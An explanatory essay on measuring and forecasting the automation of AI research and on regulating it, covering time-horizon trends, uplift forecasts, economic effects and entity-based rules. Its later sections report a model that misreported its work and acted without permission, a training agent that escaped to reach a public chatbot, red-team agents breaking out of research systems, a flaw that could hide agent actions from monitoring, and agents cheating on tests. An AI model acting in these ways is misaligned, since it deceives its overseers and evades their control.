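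Measuring how much AI research AI systems do also requires looking beyond individual tasks. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), by Chan, Padarath and colleagues, proposes several measures for companies and outside organisations to track, including the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than labour. If AI systems were replacing researchers, a laboratory should spend more on computation relative to salaries. The same thing happens when a laboratory buys more chips for larger training runs, so the measure would need careful interpretation. Chan and colleagues also want to know whether AI speeds up work on capabilities more than on safety.

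Ideally, the judges would be researchers who have no stake in the result and don't know whether a person or an AI system did the work. This matters more as the tests get harder. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

The hardest part is separating the effect of AI from other causes of progress. Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic's June account doesn't show how much recent progress came from AI rather than from more computation, more data and human research. Burtsev makes the same criticism of research benchmarks, which test parts of the feedback loop but don't show how a better model changes the productivity of later research.

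A laboratory could measure that effect directly by randomly assigning some teams its newest model and others the previous one, while keeping their staff and chips the same. Outside researchers could then compare how many improvements from each group still worked at full scale. Some teams would have to wait for the newest model, but the laboratory could run the experiment in the first weeks after training it, when there may not be enough chips to give everyone access.

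## Forecasting AI progress from each level

Forecasters usually predict AI progress by plotting the capabilities of past models and extending the trend. Researchers, chips and training methods produced those models, so this method assumes that these inputs will keep improving as they have. For example, if laboratories kept up with the trend by tripling the computation they bought each year, the forecast assumes that they will continue to do so. Epoch AI calls the extension of its own capability trend a "naive forecast".

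The assumption may be reasonable over a single year. METR found no sign at Anthropic that algorithms, computation or data would stop progress in the next 12 months. However, Infobae reports that METR changed its view of these limits several times during the assessment and isn't confident in the result.

### How long a task

The best-known trend is in METR's time horizon. METR estimates how long human experts take to complete a set of tasks, most of them in software, and gives the same tasks to AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR then fits an S-shaped curve to predict each system's chance of success from the time experts need. The 50 per cent time horizon is the expert time at which that chance is one half. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, although the model may need only minutes.

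In METR's table of January 2026, the horizon was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months later. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, because it considers longer measurements unreliable with its current tasks. The last usable value is therefore the one for Claude Opus 4.6.

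The doubling time is uncertain, partly because it depends on the tasks used to measure it. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, its estimates fell by 35 and 57 per cent for two versions of GPT-4, and rose by 55 per cent for GPT-5 and 11 per cent for Opus 4.5. The models were the same, but the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The table converts METR's doubling times into yearly growth.

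| Period and tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, new tasks | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023, new tasks | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024, old tasks | 109 days | 10× |
| Since 2024, new tasks | 89 days | 17× |

The horizon also depends on the kind of task and on how reliable the model has to be. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, AI systems would have a 50 per cent horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It predicted a horizon of hours or days at 90 per cent reliability.

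### A line with a bend in it

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks so that it doesn't rely on one set of tasks. According to Epoch AI, the record score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year. In Epoch's data of 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5. Extending the trend in record scores gives 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90 per cent interval of 166 to 176.

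A forecaster who had instead extended the line for non-reasoning models from September 2024 would have expected a record of about 144 in June 2026, when Fable 5 came out, which is almost 19 points too low. The old line failed because laboratories changed how they made models. Epoch's interval allows for errors in the scores and for the scatter of past models around the line, but it is built only from straight trend lines, so it doesn't allow for another such change.

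Even the date of the bend depends on the analysis. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated it to April 2024, with progress of about 8 points a year before and 15 after. Epoch AI also found that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024.

Progress on a newer measure, the time horizon of models that have to answer without writing out any reasoning, has already exceeded its forecast. Using data up to April 2026, researchers predicted that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and would be about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the same researchers, puts the horizon of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, at 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in the test, but even the bottom of the paper's wider range, 8 minutes, is above the forecast for 2028.

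### One year, several forecasts

A forecaster who expects the producer to change has to work out how much of the trend depends on the part that changes. If capability doubles every four months, it doubles three times in a year and grows 8 times. Now let research become v times as fast, and let c be the share of progress, measured in doublings, that comes from added computation and so doesn't speed up:

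doublings in a year = 3 × (c + (1 − c) × v)

If research is 1.5 times as fast and all progress depends on it, capability doubles 4.5 times instead of 3, growing about 23-fold. If half of the original 3 doublings come from added computation, those 1.5 stay the same, while the 1.5 from research become 2.25. The total is then 3.75 doublings, or about 13-fold growth.

| Speed of research | All progress from research | Half from added computation |
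|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 8× | 8× |
| 1.5× | 23× | 13× |
| 2× | 64× | 23× |
| 3× | 512× | 64× |

These forecasts are far apart if capability is measured by METR's time horizon, starting at 12 hours. After a year at the old pace, a model could do tasks that take an expert 96 hours, or more than two working weeks. With research 1.5 times as fast, the horizon would be about four working weeks if half the progress came from computation and nearly seven if none did. Researchers couldn't distinguish these outcomes using METR's current tasks.

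Computation plausibly accounts for half of the trend, but that share is uncertain. On Epoch's index, a tenfold increase in training computation corresponds to about 15 points. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year and has the same effect as an equal increase in computation, better methods add about 7 of the 14 points gained each year. If efficiency instead grows tenfold every year, as in the highest published estimate, better methods would add 15 points, more than the whole trend.

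A change in what produces AI systems is also hard to detect quickly. If half the trend comes from research and research becomes 1.5 times as fast, the index would rise by 17.5 points a year instead of 14. After four months the difference would be little more than 1 point, while the interval in Epoch's forecast for January is 10 points wide. After two years the difference would be 7 points.

### A jump is not a slope

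A one-time gain can raise the trend line without making it steeper. Anthropic's own version of the index rose by about 15.5 points a year until early 2026, and then by roughly 8 points in the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, a gain that would normally have taken six months. Anthropic's estimate of how much faster its models were now improving depended on when the change began. Progress was 1.86 times as fast as before if the change began with Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast, or 67 points a year, if it began with Opus 4.6.

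The higher rate relies almost entirely on one model. Extending that rate for a year from Opus 4.6, which scored about 153, gives a score of 220, compared with 174 if the jump was a one-time gain on top of the old trend. The difference equals three years of progress at the old rate. Todd noted at the time that outside estimates of Mythos's score on Epoch's public index were on trend. METR's later figure of 1.9, based on more models, is close to the lower of Anthropic's two figures.

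A one-time change can also take years to finish, which makes it look like a new rate. The essay *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, but expects a slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027 because developers have been moving computation into reinforcement learning, which started as a small share of the total. A developer can raise that share from 1 to 10 per cent, and then from 10 to 100 per cent, but a third tenfold increase would require more chips. The argument is sound if reinforcement learning caused most of the speed-up. The records in Epoch's data were still following the faster trend in June 2026.

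### Counting AI's help twice

A trend measured today already includes whatever AI contributes to research. In the four-month example, AI might already make research 1.25 times as fast as it would be without AI. If that figure rises to 1.5, research speeds up by a factor of 1.5 / 1.25, or 1.2. Capability would then grow about 12-fold in the next year, even if all progress depended on research. A forecaster who multiplied the current trend by 1.5 would predict about 23-fold growth.

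How much a trend reflects AI's help depends on whose models it includes. METR's figure of 1.9 is for Anthropic and includes unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included every developer's models. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. Either way, multiplying the industry's trend by Anthropic's speed-up would probably make the forecast too high.

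The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, found a version of this error in its own model, which uses effective compute (training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency). The group had assumed that recent progress was about as fast as it would have been with human researchers alone, so it underestimated how quickly effective compute was growing. It therefore also underestimated how much effective compute each gain in time horizon required. When the model added AI's contribution to future research, it reached its milestones too early. The group corrected this in August 2026.

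### From the laboratory to the public

A better training method helps users only after a laboratory has trained a model with it, then tested and released that model. In the worked example, research becomes 1.5 times as fast on 1 January. If the effect reaches released models four months later, their capability doubles once in those four months and three times in the other eight. At the end of the year, released models are 16 times as capable as they were at the start, while the laboratory's own models are 23 times as capable.

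The delay between training and release at Anthropic is fairly short. According to The Indian Express, the company finished training an internal model called Model 3 in August or September 2026 and a stronger one, Model 4, in September or October. Mowshowitz writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the model Anthropic released in November was a variant of Model 3. Anthropic's best public model was therefore two or three months old at release, and the company already had a stronger one internally, though Mowshowitz thinks Models 3 and 4 are reasonably close in ability.

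A constant delay before release shifts the public trend to a later date without changing its slope, so a forecaster can ignore it while progress is steady. But when the pace of progress changes, the public record still shows the old pace for a few months. A change in the delay can also mislead forecasters. If laboratories began testing each model for six months instead of two, public progress would slow for a while, even if research continued at the same pace.

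In the AI Futures Project's model, a better algorithm used to take effect as soon as someone found it. The August version simulates the training run that has to come first, which lowers the model's estimate of how likely very rapid improvement is.

### Modelling the producer

Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023) starts from what produces AI systems. In his framework, more effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the world's cognitive tasks. Some of those tasks are in chip design and software research, so automating them makes effective compute grow faster. AI also becomes more valuable, so companies invest more in it. The framework requires estimates of how much effective compute it would take to automate all cognitive tasks, how much less it would take to automate a fifth of them, and how strongly research responds to spending.

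Davidson concluded that AI had about an even chance of going from being able to do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to all of them in under three years. The forecast is for how long this transition takes, not when it starts, so a late start wouldn't count against it. The framework would look wrong if AI could do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks but still couldn't do the rest after ten more years of fast growth in effective compute.

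The AI Futures Project predicts when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. It calls an AI system this useful an "Automated Coder". To estimate how much effective compute such a system needs, the group extends the trend in METR's time horizon, AI companies' revenue or coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers.

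The group prefers uplift, because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Revenue has a similar problem, though so far it has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's index. A simplified version of the uplift forecast needs only three numbers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the quantity that grows is the uplift minus 1. With u for the uplift today, U for the uplift at which an Automated Coder exists and d for the doubling time in months:

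months to wait = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo estimates a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. These give a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, from August 2026. The next table changes one of his estimates at a time.

| Change | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | Spring 2028 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 13 months | Autumn 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | 33 months | Spring 2029 |
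| Present uplift of 1.04 | 44 months | Spring 2030 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months | Late 2027 |
| Required uplift of 32 | 25 months | Autumn 2028 |

All of these values come from the group's discussion of the evidence. Anthropic's staff survey suggested an uplift of 4. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thinks this is too low because engineers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The doubling time comes mainly from surveys in which the uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken at face value, that is a doubling every two months. The group lengthened it to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above the long-term trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it further because his colleagues thought growth was slower.

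The forecast date depends much less on the starting value than on the assumption that uplift grows exponentially. If today's uplift is 1.04 instead of 2, AI's contribution is only a twenty-fifth as large, but the milestone comes just two years later. If the uplift starts at 2 but rises by 1 every five months, it takes 90 months to reach 20, and the date moves to 2034. This forecast also extends a trend, but in how fast people at AI companies write software rather than in how good their models are.

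The group's full model lets the pace of research change as AI takes over more of the work. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports that his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group's timelines shortened slightly again in the August update. For Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, the model produced a 70 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which he lowered to 60 per cent, partly because the model might be missing things.

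These adjustments matter because the forecasters use the same model and still disagree by years. In an AI Futures Project comparison of their forecasts, Lifland guesses that the biggest source of his disagreement with Kokotajlo on coding is their different intuitions about where today's coding agents are heading.

Kokotajlo is more confident because forecasts based on time horizon, revenue and uplift give similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because all three methods use the same projection of effective compute growth. An error in that projection would move every date in the same direction. The group disclosed that Lifland had also seen results from the simple uplift model before he chose his own numbers for it.

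Someone could check the uplift forecast soon. On Kokotajlo's numbers, the uplift should reach 3 in January 2027 and 5 in June. If a careful trial in the summer of 2027 still found an uplift of 2, that would be strong evidence against his forecast. A missed date for the Automated Coder might not be, because the group now forecasts what would happen if companies went as fast as technically feasible. If regulation or a voluntary slowdown delayed the milestone, the forecast could still be right.

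### Grading an old scenario

The AI Futures Project has a longer record to check in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that it published in 2025. In the scenario, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research. In August 2026, the group compared the scenario with events and judged that the real world was moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's speed. At 75 per cent, the scenario's first year would take 16 months. If that pace continued, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 per cent, in early 2028.

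For a scenario with so much detail, this is a good result. The chapter on early 2026 described coding being automated, which happened more or less on time. In the scenario, China's best models were about six months behind, and the gap on Epoch's index is about seven months. In the next chapter, the Chinese government merged the country's AI projects and gave them priority for chips, but the group sees no sign of that. The scenario's largest numerical error was overestimating how much public concern about AI would grow, as measured by one survey.

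The group that wrote the scenario graded its own predictions, and the grade depends on which ones it includes. It dropped old predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025 and computation in late 2025, and left out the computing budget of the largest Chinese company for lack of data. The predictions about how much AI speeds up research did much worse than average. The group now thinks this is because AI was helping less at the start of the story than it had assumed, so the real world began further behind.

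METR's assessment of Anthropic came out three months after this grading. Mowshowitz reads it as putting AI's effect on research several months ahead of *AI 2027*. If he is right, the scenario's prediction about that effect, which received one of the lowest grades in August, was too slow, at least for one company. An average pace across many measures can therefore hide a large error about the process that produces AI systems, which is the part of the scenario that matters most for later progress.

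### Asking experts

Surveying experts about when they expect AI to reach a milestone doesn't require a model of AI research. Burtsev set the pace of his simulations to match such surveys, using 24 years to human-level AI, which would mean about 2050 if counted from 2026.

The input is each person's judgement, which can include things that no model covers, such as political delays. But a median date doesn't show whether people expect research to speed up but be held back by something else, or don't expect it to speed up at all. People with these two views should revise their forecasts differently when a report like METR's comes out.

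Nobody can check a forecast for 2050 soon, but researchers can also ask experts about nearer events, such as next year's benchmark scores. If scores repeatedly exceeded the median forecast, that would suggest the experts underestimate the current pace of progress, but it wouldn't refute their view of later obstacles.

A survey date of 2050 for human-level AI and Kokotajlo's 2028 date for an Automated Coder would also refer to different events. Human-level AI would have to match people across many kinds of work, while an Automated Coder only has to be worth more to an AI company than its software engineers. Both dates could be right if law, medicine and management take another two decades to automate.

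## Effects on the economy and on regulation

An AI company could pass Kokotajlo's milestone for coding while most other businesses carried on much as before. Research in a few laboratories is a small part of the economy. When it speeds up, other firms benefit only after the laboratories turn the research into better products and people change how they work to use them.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

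### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output in the wider economy. The core feedback loop needs only narrow capabilities. A model that became superb at speeding up training code would accelerate AI research even if it stayed mediocre at managing a building site.

Suppose a 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency raises the flow of new improvements by 1.2 per cent, so that progress in algorithms keeps speeding up. Broad capabilities speed up too if they gain as much from each further rise in efficiency as they did from the last. If they gain less each time, they speed up only if:

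1.2 + s > 1

Here s is the percentage change in the response of broad capabilities to efficiency when efficiency rises by 1 per cent. If s is −0.3, the sum is 0.9, and progress in broad capabilities slows down while progress in algorithms speeds up. By the time efficiency has risen 100-fold, it is growing 2.5 times as fast as at the start. But each 1 per cent gain in efficiency improves broad capabilities by only a quarter as much, so they improve at 63 per cent of their original pace.

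A shortage of data could cause this. A laboratory can give a model unlimited programming practice because a computer can check the results. The laboratory has no comparable supply of scored attempts at calming an angry customer or running a hospital ward.

Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the division is a simplification. They think an acceleration might cover most tasks whose answers are easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming. The economic effects would then be very uneven. For example, computational chemistry might produce new materials while messier work hardly changed.

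Gains in narrow capabilities could also lead to gains in broad ones. An AI system working only to raise a research benchmark score might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while people use it. A model with that algorithm could learn an unfamiliar job by doing it, as a new employee does, and the shortage of data would matter much less. However, Cunningham and colleagues also think that AI research agents might be good at small, measurable improvements and poor at major breakthroughs like this.

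### Much more code, slightly more software

Using AI to speed up one part of a job may add little to the final output. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tested this with data on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The paper covers three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

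| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Commits, the main measure of coding activity, rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent.

Developers often try a new tool when they are already busy, so simply comparing their work before and after would exaggerate the tool's effect. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active at the same point a year earlier. They didn't use developers from the same year because many might have been using AI without leaving a public trace. When they applied the same method to two coding tools that don't use AI, they found very small effects, which suggests that busy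 periods don't explain most of the result.

They attribute the shrinking gains to the people who still have to review code, fit it together and decide what to release. In their model, the output of each stage depends on the work arriving from the previous stage and on the effort people put in at this one. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. If that effort stays fixed, the output of a stage is multiplied by:

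[θ × A⁻³ + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

A is the factor by which AI multiplies the arriving work, and θ is the percentage rise in the stage's output from a 1 per cent rise in that work. If θ is 0.5, twice as much code raises the next stage's output by 21 per cent, ten times as much raises it by 26 per cent, and an unlimited amount would add almost nothing more. A tool that modestly sped up the last stages could therefore increase releases more than one that greatly sped up writing code.

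Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps has not. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them. The data are consistent with both explanations.

The 30 per cent figure is less certain than the figure for commits, because it excludes developers who hadn't released anything in the weeks before they adopted a tool, which was most of them. The tools also date from 2022 to 2025, and later models may need less review.

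The study covers public projects and leaves out software that companies write for themselves. A script that runs one AI experiment doesn't need a public release or an audience, so an AI laboratory might keep more of the gain than these developers did, although its experiments and code reviews also cause delays.

### The pace of adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI affects the economy only as fast as it is adopted. They distinguish progress in AI methods from developing useful products and from the spread of those products through the economy. That spread is usually slow because firms have to reorganize work, retrain staff and learn when they can trust the technology, and in fields such as medicine a mistake can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which did little for factories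 for decades, until owners redesigned the buildings and the flow of work around electric motors.

On this view, doubling the speed of AI research would give a hospital better models to choose from, but the hospital wouldn't test them, buy them or change its procedures twice as fast.

AI adoption can be slow in most of the economy, including hospitals, and still be fast inside AI laboratories, where it affects AI progress. A laboratory can use a model as soon as training ends, its staff know how the model works, and it needs no customer's approval. At Anthropic, the share of merged code written by Claude rose from a few per cent to more than 80 per cent in about 15 months.

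But laboratories still need money for chips, and some of it comes from customers. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even small obstacles to selling models would reduce revenue and the computation it pays for. The effect may be delayed because laboratories rely mainly on outside investors, who can pay for research long before customers do. Public opposition can limit computation more directly. Local protests led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

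### Growth as a late warning

If research can speed up before the economy does, economic growth may be a poor measure of how close AI is to changing the world. Kokotajlo made this argument several years before the AI Futures Project's current forecasts. He thinks forecasters should care most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and that this could easily happen before growth in world output rises noticeably (to about 9 per cent a year or more).

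He reasons that more capable AI would cause both events, but they might require different capabilities and happen after different delays. For example, an AI system that was extremely good at persuasion might help a small group take power without first making factories or offices more productive.

Kokotajlo finds a precedent in European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth didn't clearly speed up until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on the analogy, since other historical cases might support the opposite conclusion.

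Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wasn't convinced, because he expects AI products to reach the market much faster than earlier technologies did, so each generation could raise growth before a far better one arrived. Kokotajlo accepts that growth might come first, but his case against using growth as a warning doesn't depend on the order. If the decisive change could come years before or after an economic boom, a government that waited for the boom before acting would be taking a large risk.

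### Stopping a release and stopping training

A company or government that wants to act earlier can limit which models people may use (the product) or how laboratories develop them (the producer). OpenAI did both in September 2026.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model was better than its predecessor at finishing long tasks, but it was also more likely to misreport what it had done. It sometimes went ahead without permission, or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI cancelled the release, but according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the company is still refining the underlying model, which could help shape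 later versions of GPT-6.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes the separate incident that caused the pause in training. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to train offline exploited a weakness in the system for looking up internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then stopped all training, evaluation, and tool use of its most capable models. The model involved wasn't GPT-6.1 Astra, so cancelling that release would not have prevented the incident.

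OpenAI used the pause to let teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

If capability was doubling every four months and the pause stopped all progress, capability ended up about 6 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been, but progress could then continue at its old rate. Permanent safeguards can reduce output by more than that. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring needs extra computation equal to about 20 per cent of the use it monitors, which would mean that the same chips can do about a sixth less of the monitored work.

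It is harder for outsiders to tell whether a company is training a model than whether it has released one. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that it had resumed training three weeks earlier. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses they found in OpenAI's systems during a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

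A laboratory that withholds a model from the public can still use it for research. Exploring ChatGPT's *AI Isn't Just Improving* summarizes the interviews with 25 researchers reported in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). Seventeen of the researchers expected companies or governments to keep more of the most advanced coding and research systems for internal use. If they are right, release decisions will have less and less effect on the pace of AI research.

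### "Pacing the Frontier"

OpenAI paused voluntarily, but a laboratory that pauses alone may fall behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. In this dilemma, two laboratories would both prefer that both slow down. But a laboratory that carries on takes the lead if its rival slows down, and avoids losing ground if its rival carries on, so neither slows down.

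In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included senior executives. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They wanted governments and companies to be able to slow development later if automated research made AI improve faster than people could understand or control it, but they didn't ask for an immediate slowdown.

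The signatories wanted to be able to pace the automated research that produces new AI models. They described their request as building on existing work to monitor model releases, but this research takes place before a release.

Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* prints the open letter in full and reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. An early count suggested that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3 per cent at OpenAI and 2 per cent at Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind. The letter had more than 1,300 signatories by 4 August, when Representative Josh Gottheimer backed it and called for mandatory rules, according to his office's statement, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026).

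Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter was too mild. He objected to its listing better security and oversight among the reasons to buy time, because he doubts either would restrain an AI system that was rapidly improving itself. Mowshowitz agrees that the letter understates the danger but defends its vagueness, which let people sign without agreeing on how large the risk is or when to act.

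The letter doesn't specify the tools, and they may be hard to build. The same chips can serve customers or train the next model, so inspectors would need to know both how many chips a laboratory had and what it was running on them. One signatory, Geoff Penington of OpenAI, warned of antitrust problems, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Another OpenAI signatory, Jason Wolfe, suggested starting with domestic rules that would require companies to disclose more about training, internal use of models and the pace of progress.

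### Rules for models and rules for developers

Wolfe's proposal would place duties on companies whether or not they released anything. Lawmakers call such rules entity-based regulation when they apply because of a characteristic of the company, such as spending more than a certain amount on AI research. Model-based regulation applies to a particular model, for example because its training used a large amount of computation, and many of its duties begin when the developer releases the model.

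| Event | Rule that starts at release | Rule for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| A large company sells an unsafe model | Applies | Applies if it covers product testing |
| An agent escapes during training | Doesn't apply | Applies |
| A laboratory uses an unreleased model for research | Doesn't apply | Applies |
| A small company releases a powerful model | Applies | Doesn't apply |

The case for regulating releases is that a release is a clear event with a specific model to test. The public is exposed to a model mainly after release, and if the developer lets people download it, nobody can take it back. Regulators also don't have to supervise research that may never lead to a product.

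But a release rule comes too late to prevent harm during development. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any release decision. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), American state lawmakers called recent reports of agents cheating on tests and hacking companies a "warning shot". Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety* quotes OpenAI as saying that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

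A model-based rule could apply earlier, when a training run passes a computation threshold, but better algorithms would weaken it. If efficiency triples each year, after three years a developer could use less than 4 per cent of the computation to match a model that only just passes the threshold today. Lawmakers could lower the threshold, but it would then also cover many ordinary models.

Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 for entity-based regulation, which sets rules for the developer, partly because computation is an unreliable guide to a model's risks. Such rules can cover the developer's security, experiments and internal use of AI, and they don't need rewriting whenever training methods change. They would also apply to automated research, which Ball predicts in his newsletter post *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* will happen "almost entirely behind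 closed doors". Ball has since joined OpenAI, which such rules would cover.

The main weakness of entity-based rules is that a spending threshold can miss a dangerous developer. A small company might distil a larger company's model, or copy its methods, for a fraction of the original cost. Regulators must also judge a company's internal practices, which is harder than testing a finished model and would give them access to valuable secrets. The required paperwork could also slow down the largest laboratories without making them safer.

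Lawmakers can combine the two approaches. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers developers that train models above a computation threshold and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers have to publish safety information when they release a new model and send the state government summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law doesn't give the state the power to slow research.
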